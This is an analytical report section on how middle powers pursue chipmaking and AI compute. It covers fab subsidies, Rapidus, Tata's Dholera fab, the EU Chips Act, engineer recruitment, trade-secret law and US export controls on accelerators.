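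The case for a subsidy is stronger when other companies also benefit, because a company will not pay to teach its competitors. But both studies find that this benefit crosses borders, so if Japan subsidises a foundry, some of the benefit goes to foundries in South Korea and the United States. Irwin and Klenow therefore saw no clear reason to favour domestic companies over foreign ones.

Security of supply may be the best argument for subsidies in a state worried about losing access to chips. Bown and Wang (2024) identify the concentration of production in parts of East Asia as one of the main concerns behind recent chip policies. A government might reasonably pay for a second source even if that source's chips always cost more. It should then treat the subsidy as a recurring insurance premium and not expect the money back.

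Ordinary production subsidies also give chipmakers only a small cost advantage. Goldberg and colleagues find that, after accounting for the factors in their model, production costs were 6.8% lower in Japan than in Taiwan, 6.6% lower in South Korea and 4.9% lower in Europe. They attribute these differences to subsidies. On their learning curve, a competitor could cancel out Japan's advantage with about a fifth more experience, and TSMC's lead over a newcomer is far larger than that.

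How long the benefit lasts depends on the product. Irwin and Klenow found that experience making one generation of memory chips usually helped little with the next, so a subsidy might give a company an advantage for only three to five years. This is also encouraging for latecomers. Seven companies entered the market for 64-kilobit chips without experience of the previous generation, while five older producers left. For logic chips, the foundry estimates suggest that experience with one process helps somewhat with another, which favours starting with older chips.

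A subsidy also has to fund the work that raises yields. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that yields improve because engineers deliberately work on them, and that high output alone is not enough. Some of what the engineers learn applies only to the plant where they developed the process, and is lost when the process moves. A grant for a building therefore produces little learning unless the fab also has engineers, wafers to test and a partner who can help rebuild the lost knowledge.

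Goldberg and colleagues find that every successful latecomer to chipmaking they know of had strong state support early on, and that only the United States built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. But governments also supported Chartered and Silterra, which did not succeed, so the first finding does not show that state support leads to success.

### Five ways to pay

Governments have several ways to support a fab, and each solves a different problem.

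| Instrument | Problem it addresses | When the state pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The fab costs more than investors will pay | Mostly during construction | The money is gone if the fab finds no customers |
| Tax credit | Building is cheaper in another country | After the company invests | Of little use to a company without profits, unless the state refunds it in cash |
| State shareholding | Investors will not accept years of losses | Early, and often again later | Politically hard to stop |
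| Loan guarantee | Banks fear that the company will default | Only if it does | The company must still repay the loan |
| Purchase commitment | Nobody wants to be the first customer | When the fab delivers | Does not pay for construction |

A grant lowers the number of wafers a fab has to sell to break even. If a government paid half the cost of the $30 billion fab, the owner would break even at 100,000 wafers a year instead of 200,000. A tax credit can have much the same effect for an established company. The United States gives companies a credit worth 35% of what they spend on new fabs, which suits Intel or TSMC because they can afford to build before they receive the credit.

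Start-ups are more likely to need shareholders and guarantees. Shareholders absorb losses without asking for repayment and share in the profit if the company succeeds. A guarantee lowers the interest rate on a loan, and a cut from 9% to 4% on $15 billion would save $750 million a year. But a guarantee given too early only delays default, since a fab with a 20% yield cannot repay even a low-interest loan.

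Governments use purchase commitments less, although a guaranteed order keeps wafers moving through the fab while engineers learn to raise the yield, and the government pays nothing for chips that do not work. But even an order for all the accelerators in a gigawatt data centre would take only about 17% of the wafers the fab must sell to break even without a grant. The government would also have to find someone willing to use the first chips, which would probably be inferior.

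Goldberg and colleagues examined 58 chip policies introduced between 2010 and 2022. Governments aimed to expand or improve production in 34 of them and supported research and development in 30 (some did both). They usually used grants, tax measures, loans and shareholdings. None of these provides a manufacturing process, which a new company has to develop, license or obtain from a partner.

### Rapidus in Japan

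Rapidus is trying to start at the frontier of chipmaking, which neither Samsung nor TSMC did. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido. They initially contributed 7.3 billion yen, about 0.3% of what the Japanese government has since committed.

By June 2026 state support for Rapidus had reached about 2.6 trillion yen, or roughly $17 billion. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of more than 2.35 trillion yen, which probably leaves out the government's share purchases. Japan is using most of the instruments in the table, though it has not provided a large order for chips. It paid for research and equipment, bought shares with veto rights over major decisions, and passed a law in 2025 that allows it to guarantee the company's loans.

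Rapidus got its tools quickly. ASML began installing an EUV machine in December 2024, a little over two years after Rapidus was founded. The pilot line started in April 2025 and had produced its first working 2 nm transistors by July. Export controls caused no serious delay because Japan has good relations with the Netherlands and the United States.

Rapidus ran into trouble when it tried to combine its transistors into memory. Every advanced processor contains SRAM, fast memory that stores data next to the circuits using it. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors and holds one bit. The transistors must match closely, or the cell may lose its data or fail to store new data.

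A processor can have hundreds of millions of these cells, and almost all of them have to work. If a chip has 500 million cells and one in 100 million fails at random, it will have five bad cells on average, and fewer than 1% of chips will have none. If one in a billion fails, about 61% of chips will have no bad cells. Manufacturers add spare cells to replace some of the bad ones, but spares can't make up for frequent failures.

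In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had not yet made working SRAM cells. The company had needed them by the summer to stay on schedule, so it is at least several months behind, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reports that the company's transistors work but its memory cells apparently do not. Rapidus replied that its research was confidential and that it still intended to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026)).

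Three weeks later Rapidus dropped its plan to start making standard chips and chips for AI data centres at the same time. It still expects to start making standard chips for uses such as cars and robots in that period, probably in small numbers. It has postponed full production of the data-centre chips until fiscal 2028 (which begins in April 2028) or later.

Rapidus attributes the delay to customers, who now want more from their AI chips than they did when the company made its plans. Before customers can design a chip, they need a process design kit, a set of rules and models that describes what the fab can make. Rapidus now expects to supply the standard kit in early 2027 and the one for AI chips around 2028, according to Faisal.

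This explanation is plausible but incomplete. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, also describes problems with stable production and slow progress on SRAM memory cells. Both kinds of chip use the same 2 nm process, so if Rapidus cannot fix its SRAM soon, the standard chips will probably be late too.

TSMC began steady production of 2 nm chips for Apple in the summer of 2026. Even if Rapidus meets its new schedule, it will start making AI chips about two to three years later, or roughly one generation behind. That would still be remarkable for a company founded in 2022, but TSMC will have had the time in between to raise its yield and cut its prices.

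Rapidus can therefore advance only as fast as it gains know-how. IBM trained its engineers but licensed it a process untested in mass production, so Rapidus has to find the faults itself. It hopes to learn faster than other fabs by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which gives engineers results from each wafer sooner. This approach fits the evidence that yields improve through deliberate work, but Rapidus has not yet shown that faster results can make up for a small number of wafers.

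Another project in Japan supports this conclusion. TSMC started building a fab in Kumamoto in 2022, with up to 476 billion yen from the government, and was mass-producing chips there by the end of 2024. The fab makes much older types of chip, so its task was easier. But TSMC also brought a process that already worked, and two companies that needed the chips, Sony and the car-parts supplier Denso, bought shares in the fab.

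A lack of customers could become the next constraint for Rapidus. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers in July but none that had committed to a large order. The company aims for positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and a stock market listing in fiscal 2031, and Faisal notes that the delay could make both harder. In October the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said the government would support Rapidus until it was financially viable. That reassures potential customers but gives the state no obvious point at which to end its support.

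### Tata's fab at Dholera

India offered generous subsidies before it had companies able to use them. It announced a $1.6 billion electronics programme in 2012 and approved two groups' plans for fabs in 2014, but neither group built one. In 2021 it started a larger programme worth about $10 billion. The mining company Vedanta and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn proposed a $19.5 billion project, but they did not secure a partner with a suitable manufacturing process, and Foxconn withdrew in 2023.

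Tata Electronics, part of India's largest conglomerate, solved that problem by working with Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry that supplies the technology and trains Tata's staff. In February 2024 the government approved their plan for a fab at Dholera, in the state of Gujarat. The fab is meant to cost about $11 billion and process 50,000 wafers a month. The national government pays half and Gujarat about a fifth, leaving Tata roughly 30%.

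Tata pledged to make chips as advanced as 28 nm, and ministers hoped for the first ones by the end of 2026. The fab will now reportedly start with 90 nm chips, and the first wafer is expected in 2028.

Starting with an easier process is sensible for a company that has never made chips, and it fits what Taiwan did in the 1970s. But if the foundry estimates apply, Tata would learn only as much about 28 nm chips from making 100,000 wafers of 90 nm chips as it would from making 18,000 wafers of 28 nm chips.

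Older chips also bring in less money. Suppose a 28 nm wafer sells for $3,000, a 90 nm wafer sells for $1,600, and either costs $1,000 to process. A full year's output of 600,000 wafers would leave $1.2 billion after running costs at 28 nm, enough to cover the fab's cost of $1.1 billion a year over ten years. At 90 nm it would leave $360 million, about a third of that cost. Tata's own share is $330 million a year, so it could break even on 90 nm chips only because the public pays the rest, and only if it sold every wafer in competition with Chinese foundries.

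The pace of Tata's project depends mainly on how quickly it can learn Powerchip's processes and train enough people. Tools are a minor constraint, because Tata can start on 90 nm with uncontrolled machines and will probably get Dutch licences for the immersion scanners it needs at 28 nm. The state pays most of the bill, so money is not holding up the project either. Once the fab works, finding customers may be harder, though Tata has some advantage because its group makes cars and assembles phones.

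The fab will not give India frontier compute, because even at 28 nm it would be many generations behind the processes used for accelerators. It could make other chips for AI data centres, such as those that regulate power. With additional equipment, it might also make interposers, which join processors to memory. Tata is building a packaging plant in Assam, so interposers would be a more natural route into the AI supply chain than processors.

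The government seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The second stage of its programme, Semicon 2.0, is meant to support Indian makers of chipmaking equipment and materials, chip designs owned by Indian companies, and research and training centres. These areas cost less to enter than a leading-edge fab and make better use of India's many chip designers. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has also spoken of reaching 3 nm manufacturing by 2032. That date is not realistic unless an established chipmaker builds the fab, since India's first 90 nm wafer is not due until 2028.

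### The European Chips Act

The European Union has better access to tools than Japan or India because its fabs need no licence for ASML's scanners. But it has struggled to persuade companies to build advanced fabs there.

The European Chips Act took effect in September 2023 and aimed to raise the EU's share of the world chip market from about 10% to 20% by 2030. Because the market was expected to double, Europe would have had to roughly quadruple its chip sales by value. The EU said the Act would mobilise 43 billion euros, but most of this would have to come from governments and companies. The Act helped new fabs mainly by letting national governments subsidise any plant that was the first of its kind in Europe.

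This gave companies considerable influence over what the EU got. A government could offer aid for a fab that a company wanted to build, but no one in Brussels could order a particular fab that Europe needed. The richest governments could also offer the most aid.

In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target, citing the European Commission's forecast of 11.7% by 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022. The Commission controlled only about 4.5 billion euros, or 5% of the 86 billion it expected public bodies and companies to spend on the programme by 2030. The largest chipmakers had together budgeted 405 billion euros for investment from 2020 to 2023.

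The target also had little to do with AI. A country can raise its market share without making any AI accelerators by selling more power and car chips, in which European companies are already strong.

Intel's planned fabs in Magdeburg were the exception. They would have made some of the most advanced processors in the world. Intel announced the project in March 2022 and later raised its budget to 30 billion euros, of which the German government agreed to pay 9.9 billion. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025.

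Germany did not get its Intel plant despite offering a third of the cost, so a lack of public money was not the main problem. Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and its foundry business had too few outside customers to fill its existing fabs. Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, decided to build only when customers had committed to buying the chips. Intel did not lack tools or experience in Europe either, because it already ran an EUV fab in Ireland. Germany had not yet paid the aid, so it kept its money, but it had spent more than three years preparing for the plant.

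The fab that TSMC is building in Dresden has gone better. It costs about 10 billion euros, and the German government is paying half. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10% and expect to use its chips. From about 2027 it will make 28 nm to 12 nm chips for cars and factories, because its owners need them. The pace of both German projects depended on customers, and the less advanced one survived because it had them.

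Europe has few companies that buy frontier processors in large numbers. It no longer has a major phone maker, and most of its cloud services come from American companies that order their chips from TSMC. A bigger grant would make a fab in Europe cheaper without changing this.

The EU is now revising the Act. In September 2025 all 27 member states signed a Dutch-led declaration calling for a new version with faster approvals and better-coordinated funding. Faster approvals would help, but they would not have saved the Magdeburg project. Creating demand would be more useful, for example by linking public purchases of computing capacity to chips made in Europe.

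The EU's plan for up to five AI "gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced accelerators each, could provide initial demand for a European fab. Even if all five ordered their chips from the same fab, their combined order would be no bigger than that for a gigawatt data centre, so the fab would still need private customers for most of its output.

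## Where the engineers come from

A leading-edge fab employs roughly 2,000 to 2,500 engineers and technicians. Most middle powers could train that many people while the fab was being built, but they would struggle to find the few hundred who have already raised the yield of a new process. Those people mostly work for TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the toolmakers. Countries have gained this experience by bringing emigrants home, hiring from the leading companies and sending staff to a partner.

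### What a recipe leaves out

A fab records its process as recipes, which set the temperature, pressure, gas flow and time for each machine at each step. A company can license or steal these recipes, but they rarely work unchanged in another fab, because every step depends on the ones before it and on the particular machines used.

Suppose a polishing machine leaves a film 2 nm too thick near the edge of the wafer. The next etch, timed for the intended thickness, doesn't get all the way through the film there, and weeks later the dies around the edge fail an electrical test. The test shows a ring of failed dies but not the cause, which could also be uneven resist or a worn part in the etching chamber. An engineer who has seen this pattern before knows which cause to check first.

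Good guesses about the cause of a fault matter because experiments are slow. If a process has 500 steps with ten settings each, about 12.5 million pairs of settings might affect each other. Engineers can test only a few of them, by splitting a batch of wafers and running each part differently. If they can test five suspected causes in each 90-day pass through the fab, a team with twenty suspects could need four passes, or almost a year. A team experienced enough to narrow the list to five would need only one. Engineers can check some faults faster by running only a few steps, but others appear only in finished chips.

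Even a company that owns a chipmaking process may not know which details matter. Under its Copy Exactly policy, Intel reproduces its development plant in later fabs as closely as it can, including details that seem unimportant. A newcomer with different machines has to adapt the recipes instead. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors alleged that a former Samsung engineer had copied out about 600 process steps by hand before joining the Chinese memory maker CXMT. The prosecutors said CXMT's team, which included other former Samsung staff, still had to adjust the process to its own equipment.

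### Four kinds of staff

Chip designers and process engineers do very different jobs, but official figures often count both as "semiconductor engineers". The table uses McKinsey's staffing figures, from *New tactics for new talent*, for a fab that processes 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. The number of tool service engineers is a rough estimate based on an assumed 500 major machines and one resident engineer for every three to five of them.

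| Kind of staff | Main work | Usual employer | Number at one leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Turn a product's requirements into a circuit layout | Design companies such as Nvidia | None needed to run the line |
| Process engineers and other fab engineers | Develop recipes, make the steps work together, trace faults | The fab's owner | 1,100–1,350 |
| Tool service engineers | Install, calibrate and repair machines | Toolmakers such as ASML | About 100–170 |
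| Technicians | Maintain machines and keep production moving | The fab's owner | 950–1,200 |

More than doubling the fab's capacity increases its staff by only about a quarter, so a small national fab would need nearly as many people as a large one. Counts that include managers and support staff are higher. *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High Skilled Foreign Talent*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated 27,000 jobs at eight new American fabs, or about 3,400 each.

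A company that develops its own processes needs a more educated workforce than one that only runs them. TSMC had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. About 48% were professionals and 29% were technicians, and more than half of all staff had a master's degree or doctorate. In American fabs, scientists and engineers make up 39% of the workforce, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026).

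Technicians are the easiest to train locally. Karsten and Koslosky find that 82% of technician jobs at American foundries required no more than a high school diploma in 2022. Engineers from other industries typically need one or two years of extra training, which a company could provide during the roughly three years it takes to build a fab. This training would make them useful on a team but wouldn't prepare them to lead one. If one in six engineers needed to have brought up a process before, the fab would need about 200 engineers with that experience.

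The engineers are hard to hire because "every new fab is competing for that same small pool", as the Indian industrialist Rahul Garg put it in Business Standard's *India needs fresh graduates, returning experts to bridge semicon talent gap* (2026).

### Emigrants who came back to Taiwan

For decades many of Taiwan's best engineering graduates went to the United States to study and stayed to work for companies such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments, where they gained experience that Taiwan could not yet provide. Once ITRI and the new chip companies offered comparable work, often with shares, some came back. By 2000 returnees had founded about two-fifths of the companies in the Hsinchu science park, where TSMC and UMC have their headquarters.

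Morris Chang is the best-known returnee, but TSMC also recruited the people who developed its processes. Chiang Shang-yi left Hewlett-Packard in 1997 to run TSMC's research and development. Burn Lin, who had spent 22 years at IBM, joined in 2000. In 2002, when most of the industry was preparing to switch to 157 nm light, Lin argued that chipmakers should instead put water under the lens of a 193 nm scanner. ASML and its competitors adopted the idea, which became immersion lithography.

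China has benefited in the same way. Gerald Yin founded the toolmaker AMEC in Shanghai in 2004. He had worked as a process engineer at Intel and held posts at Lam Research and Applied Materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*.

A government can pay for engineers' moves and housing, but it cannot quickly create a generation of emigrants with the right jobs. India has many engineers at American chip companies, and its industry leaders want incentives to bring them back, though a fab needs manufacturing engineers more than design engineers. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have few emigrants in either field and would mostly have to hire foreigners.

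### Liang Mong-song and the former ASML engineers

Liang Mong-song helped three rival foundries make advanced chips. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Hu Chenming, who later became TSMC's technology chief, according to Business Next. At TSMC he worked on the FinFET, the transistor with a raised fin that chipmakers adopted for the 16/14 nm generation. AppleInsider reports that he left in 2009, after nearly 20 years, when TSMC passed him over for the job of leading research and development.

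Liang then joined Samsung, which began mass-producing 14 nm FinFET chips before TSMC had its equivalent ready. Taiwan's *CommonWealth* magazine, cited by CDRinfo, credited him with a key role in that result. TSMC sued him for passing on trade secrets. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The ruling set an important precedent, but Samsung was already selling its 14 nm chips.

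Liang moved to SMIC in 2017. In *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, Lien and Shen expected him to help the company start FinFET production. SMIC was making 14 nm chips by 2019 and then developed its 7 nm processes. Liang wrote a resignation letter in 2020 but did not leave. In it he said that he and more than 2,000 engineers had covered five generations of technology in three years.

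Liang had an obvious interest in that account, and both Samsung and SMIC had money, good machines and large teams before he arrived. Still, SMIC had less success when it allegedly relied on copied documents. TSMC sued it in 2006, accusing it of copying stolen information "word for word", including the typing errors, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The companies settled in 2009, and SMIC remained several years behind. Its later progress suggests that an experienced leader can save a capable company years of mistakes, though nobody can say how many.

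China's EUV programme has recruited toolmaking experts on a larger scale. Lin Nan, who leads one of the light-source groups, worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers working in the Shenzhen laboratory under false names. People close to the project said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000 and help buying homes.

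Bonuses of $700,000 each for 200 experienced engineers would cost $140 million, less than 1% of the price of a leading-edge fab. A rich middle power could easily afford that. It would have more trouble persuading 200 people to risk good careers on a company that might never find customers.

### Training at IBM and Powerchip

Rapidus and Tata both send staff to the companies that license technology to them. Rapidus sent its first seven engineers to IBM's research centre in Albany, New York, in April 2023, and had sent about 100 by early 2024, according to the Government of Japan (2024). Asia Business Daily's *"Samsung, Step Aside"... 100 Nippon Rapids Employees Dispatched to IBM Lab* reports a plan for 200, with half the engineers working on production processes. Rapidus has also looked for people who developed chips at Japanese electronics companies between the 1990s and the early 2000s,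 according to DIGITIMES. These veterans know how to run a fab, but their experience in Japan predates both FinFETs and the newer transistors in 2 nm chips.

Powerchip has a broader agreement with Tata. Tata Group says that Powerchip helps design and build the fab, licenses the technology, sends engineers to transfer it and trains a "seed" team in its own fab in Taiwan. Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training* reports that Tata has sent "a couple of hundred" people so far and quotes a person familiar with the plans as saying that "Talent is the biggest gap." TrendForce reports that Powerchip told Bloomberg it usually transfers older processes first.

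About 200 trainees would make up roughly one in six of a leading-edge fab's engineers, so both companies are training a core group that can teach the rest. Trainees at Powerchip see a fab that has to deliver good wafers every day, though on much older processes. Those at Albany can study the causes of poor yield on an experimental line, but the line does not make chips in large numbers, which may help explain why Rapidus has had such trouble turning its working transistors into memory cells.

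### India's chip designers

India has nearly 20% of the world's chip designers, according to IANS's *India accounts for nearly 20 pc of world's semiconductor design workforce* (2026). Many work in the Indian offices of foreign companies. In 2022, the government set out to train 85,000 semiconductor engineers in ten years, and it reached that number by 2026, according to Business Standard. The government now aims to train another 100,000 in six years.

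These numbers are many times a fab's workforce, but IANS describes the 85,000 as design engineers. Designers work with software that represents the fab as a set of rules, so they may never see its machines. They could help Tata test chips or prepare design kits for its customers, but most would have to retrain to work on etching or deposition. ORF Middle East, a think tank, suggests that India's designers could help develop a rival EUV scanner. That would need specialists in optics, lasers and precision mechanics, who are not counted among the chip designers.

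Ashok Chandak, who heads India's electronics and semiconductor association, told Business Standard that students cannot learn chipmaking entirely in classrooms and called for pilot lines in several parts of the country. A pilot line costs far less than a fab and lets students make mistakes without ruining customers' wafers. Taiwan trained engineers this way at ITRI's plant before it had a chip industry.

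### American rules on people and knowledge

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict the work that "US persons" could do for advanced Chinese fabs. The term includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. The rule took effect on 12 October, five days after the first equipment rules in the same package (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

The current rule, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, covers machines and materials that would otherwise fall outside American export controls. Americans need a licence to deliver or service these items at an advanced fab in China, or to authorise their shipment there. For some listed tools, they need one to carry out or authorise any delivery to China, whatever the buyer plans to make. Officials normally review applications with a presumption of refusal. The rule does not cover clerical work or ordinary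 chip packaging.

Companies reacted within days. Naura told its American employees to stop research work, and ASML told its staff in the United States to stop dealing with Chinese customers (Gordon, 2022, *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*). Pan, Cao and Qu reported that Lam Research was also withdrawing American engineers, and the South China Morning Post reported that the memory maker YMTC had stood down its American workers.

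The longer-term effect on AMEC was smaller. Three American research staff gave up core technical roles in August 2023, according to Zhang (2025). Two more later gave up such roles but stayed at the company, leaving seven people on its core technical list, Shen reported. Yin, the founder, kept his job but changed nationality. AMEC listed him as American in its 2022 annual report and as Chinese in its 2024 report, according to Caixin Global (2026). The company lost some expertise because of the rule but kept growing.

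BIS has since narrowed the rule. Its guidance exempted development work not directly linked to supplying or servicing particular items for advanced Chinese fabs, although JD Supra doubted that this gave Americans at Chinese companies much comfort. BIS also exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in two groups of friendly countries, unless the company is majority Chinese-owned. An American can therefore do some work at ASML that the rule still prohibits at Naura.

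The rule does not prevent an American from running a fab in India or Saudi Arabia, but the United States also controls technical knowledge. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer, even inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country. Since 2024 the United States has required licences to export know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in 2 nm chips, with exceptions for countries that have similar controls. IBM can therefore teach Rapidus more easily than it could teach a company in a country without an exception.

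### Trade secrets in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea employ most of the people with experience of the newest processes, and both punish leaks severely. Taiwan's law allows up to ten years in prison for taking a trade secret for use abroad. In 2022 it added a separate offence of economic espionage, with up to 12 years, for technologies the government considers critical, including manufacturing at 14 nm and below. Chinese companies also need permission to operate in Taiwan, and investigators have raided firms that allegedly hid their Chinese ownership to recruit engineers.

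South Korea sets a minimum of three years in prison for leaking a "national core technology" abroad, and a 2022 law sets a minimum of five years for the most strategic technologies. That law also lets companies sign agreements with key specialists that limit their moves to foreign competitors.

Engineers can be prosecuted over trade secrets even if they go to work for a company in a friendly country. In 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Japan's Tokyo Electron with obtaining 2 nm secrets from old colleagues. In April 2026 a court sentenced a former TSMC engineer to ten years for a 2 nm leak, according to a headline in Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TPE:2330)*. A middle power that recruits from TSMC or Samsung would have to make sure its new staff bring no files.

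It is easier to prove in court that someone copied a document than that they used judgement gained at work. Courts also have little power over people who have left the country. ASML won $845 million in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, but Reuters found that the defendant filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing. European privacy law also limits how far ASML can track its former employees.

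### AI as a substitute for engineers

Chip designers are the engineers AI can most easily replace, because they do nearly all their work on computers. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports that design software companies demonstrated autonomous chip design in 2026 and are competing to sell it. Rapidus plans to offer customers an AI tool that predicts the speed, size and power use of their chip if Rapidus made it, so that they can consider the company without paying for a full design study. If such tools let a small team design an accelerator, countries with few designers would gain the most, and India's large design workforce would be less of an advantage.

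In the fab, AI has so far mainly sped up calculations. In February 2026 an Nvidia executive told DIGITIMES that the company's chips could speed up lithography calculations by up to 70 times, and that fabs were extending the same methods to inspection and defect detection. The 70-fold figure is a supplier's best case, and it concerns computing time, not the number of engineers. If a 90-day experiment consists of 80 days of processing and 10 of calculation, making the calculation 70 times faster shortens the experiment by only 11%.

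AI would save more time if it could identify which experiments engineers should run. In the earlier example, cutting twenty suspected causes to five, as an experienced engineer can, would save three of the four passes. But a model needs examples of faults and their causes, and a new fab has few of its own. TSMC has records from decades of production, so AI could initially help it more than its challengers. A newcomer would benefit most if its partner shared production records as well as recipes, and Powerchip has more records to offer than IBM.

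## Running imported chips or ordering home-designed ones abroad

A state without a fab can import finished accelerators or design its own and pay a foreign foundry to make them. Most middle powers import, because importing is faster and the chips are better. Either way, the United States can block new chips, and in June 2026 it showed that it can also cut off the AI models that run on them. Chips already installed and models already downloaded keep working, but they soon fall behind the frontier.

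### Data centres in operation and on paper

The AI computers that middle-power governments already control are small by frontier standards. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany owned by an EU body, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which give it 2% of Colossus 2's capacity. The planned ones are much larger. Most of the figures in the table come from the companies' and governments' own announcements.

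| Project | Chips | Power | Owner and operator | Their home law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | About 16 MW | EuroHPC, an EU body; Jülich research centre | EU and German | Running since 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 5 MW | University of Bristol | British | Running since 2025 |
| Stargate UAE | Not announced | 1 GW | G42 of Abu Dhabi; OpenAI and Oracle | Emirati and American | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
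| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand | 500 MW | Humain, a state-owned company | Saudi | Planned over five years from 2025 |
| Nvidia's agreements in South Korea | Over 260,000 | Not announced | The government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver | South Korean | Announced in October 2025 |
| Loughton, United Kingdom | 23,000 | 50 MW | Nscale, with Microsoft as customer | British and American | Deliveries due from early 2027 |
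| Bell AI Fabric, Canada | Not announced | 500 MW | Bell Canada | Canadian | Announced in 2025 |
| Noetra, Japan | 27,500 | Not announced | A venture with 44 Japanese investors | Japanese | Planned |

At 2 kW per accelerator, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would power about 100,000 chips, and South Korea's 260,000 chips would need about 520 MW. The South Korean chips will be spread across many sites, so they will not form one frontier cluster.

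The EU first proposed five gigafactories. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven, with up to 10 billion euros of public money, and that it hopes to attract at least 20 billion more from investors. The total would be about $35 billion, roughly what the single New Carlisle data centre cost. If each of the seven had 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 apiece, the chips alone would cost $28 billion.

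Local law covers the building, the electricity and the data in each of these projects. American courts and agencies also have authority over American operators, such as OpenAI and Oracle in Abu Dhabi. American export rules apply to the chips, whoever owns them. Noetra is Japanese apart from its Nvidia chips, but Brookings points out that these leave it exposed to American jurisdiction. Chatham House still counts a domestic data centre as a partial gain in sovereignty, even when foreign companies build it.

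### Country caps and bilateral deals

The United States has restricted sales of the best accelerators to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a worldwide system in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Eighteen close allies, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, could import almost freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Everyone else got a quota, which BIS expressed in total processing performance (TPP):

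TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The standard quota was 790 million TPP per country until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, which would draw only about 75 MW. Approved companies could import more, but India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states would have had to plan around the caps. So would Poland and several other EU members, although France and Germany were among the eighteen allies.

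The caps never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce them and began to negotiate with governments one at a time. Its agreement with the United Arab Emirates covers 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, which would be at least 25 times the old quota if all were recent models. Reuters reported that a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres on at least the same scale and to tighten their rules against diversion.

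Licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, provided both met security and reporting requirements. G42's allocation was about a third of what it had expected to receive in a year.

### The November 2026 rule

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips remotely. The rule also formally repealed most of the 2025 system.

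Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rule restores the earlier licence requirements and extends them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. As a result, six of the sixteen middle powers in Chatham House's comparison need American licences for the best accelerators: Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that officials will decide licence applications for the five new countries case by case. Singapore's government is discussing with American officials how trusted companies could keep their access.

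In those five countries, US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one. The exemption favours the data centres that the host state controls least.

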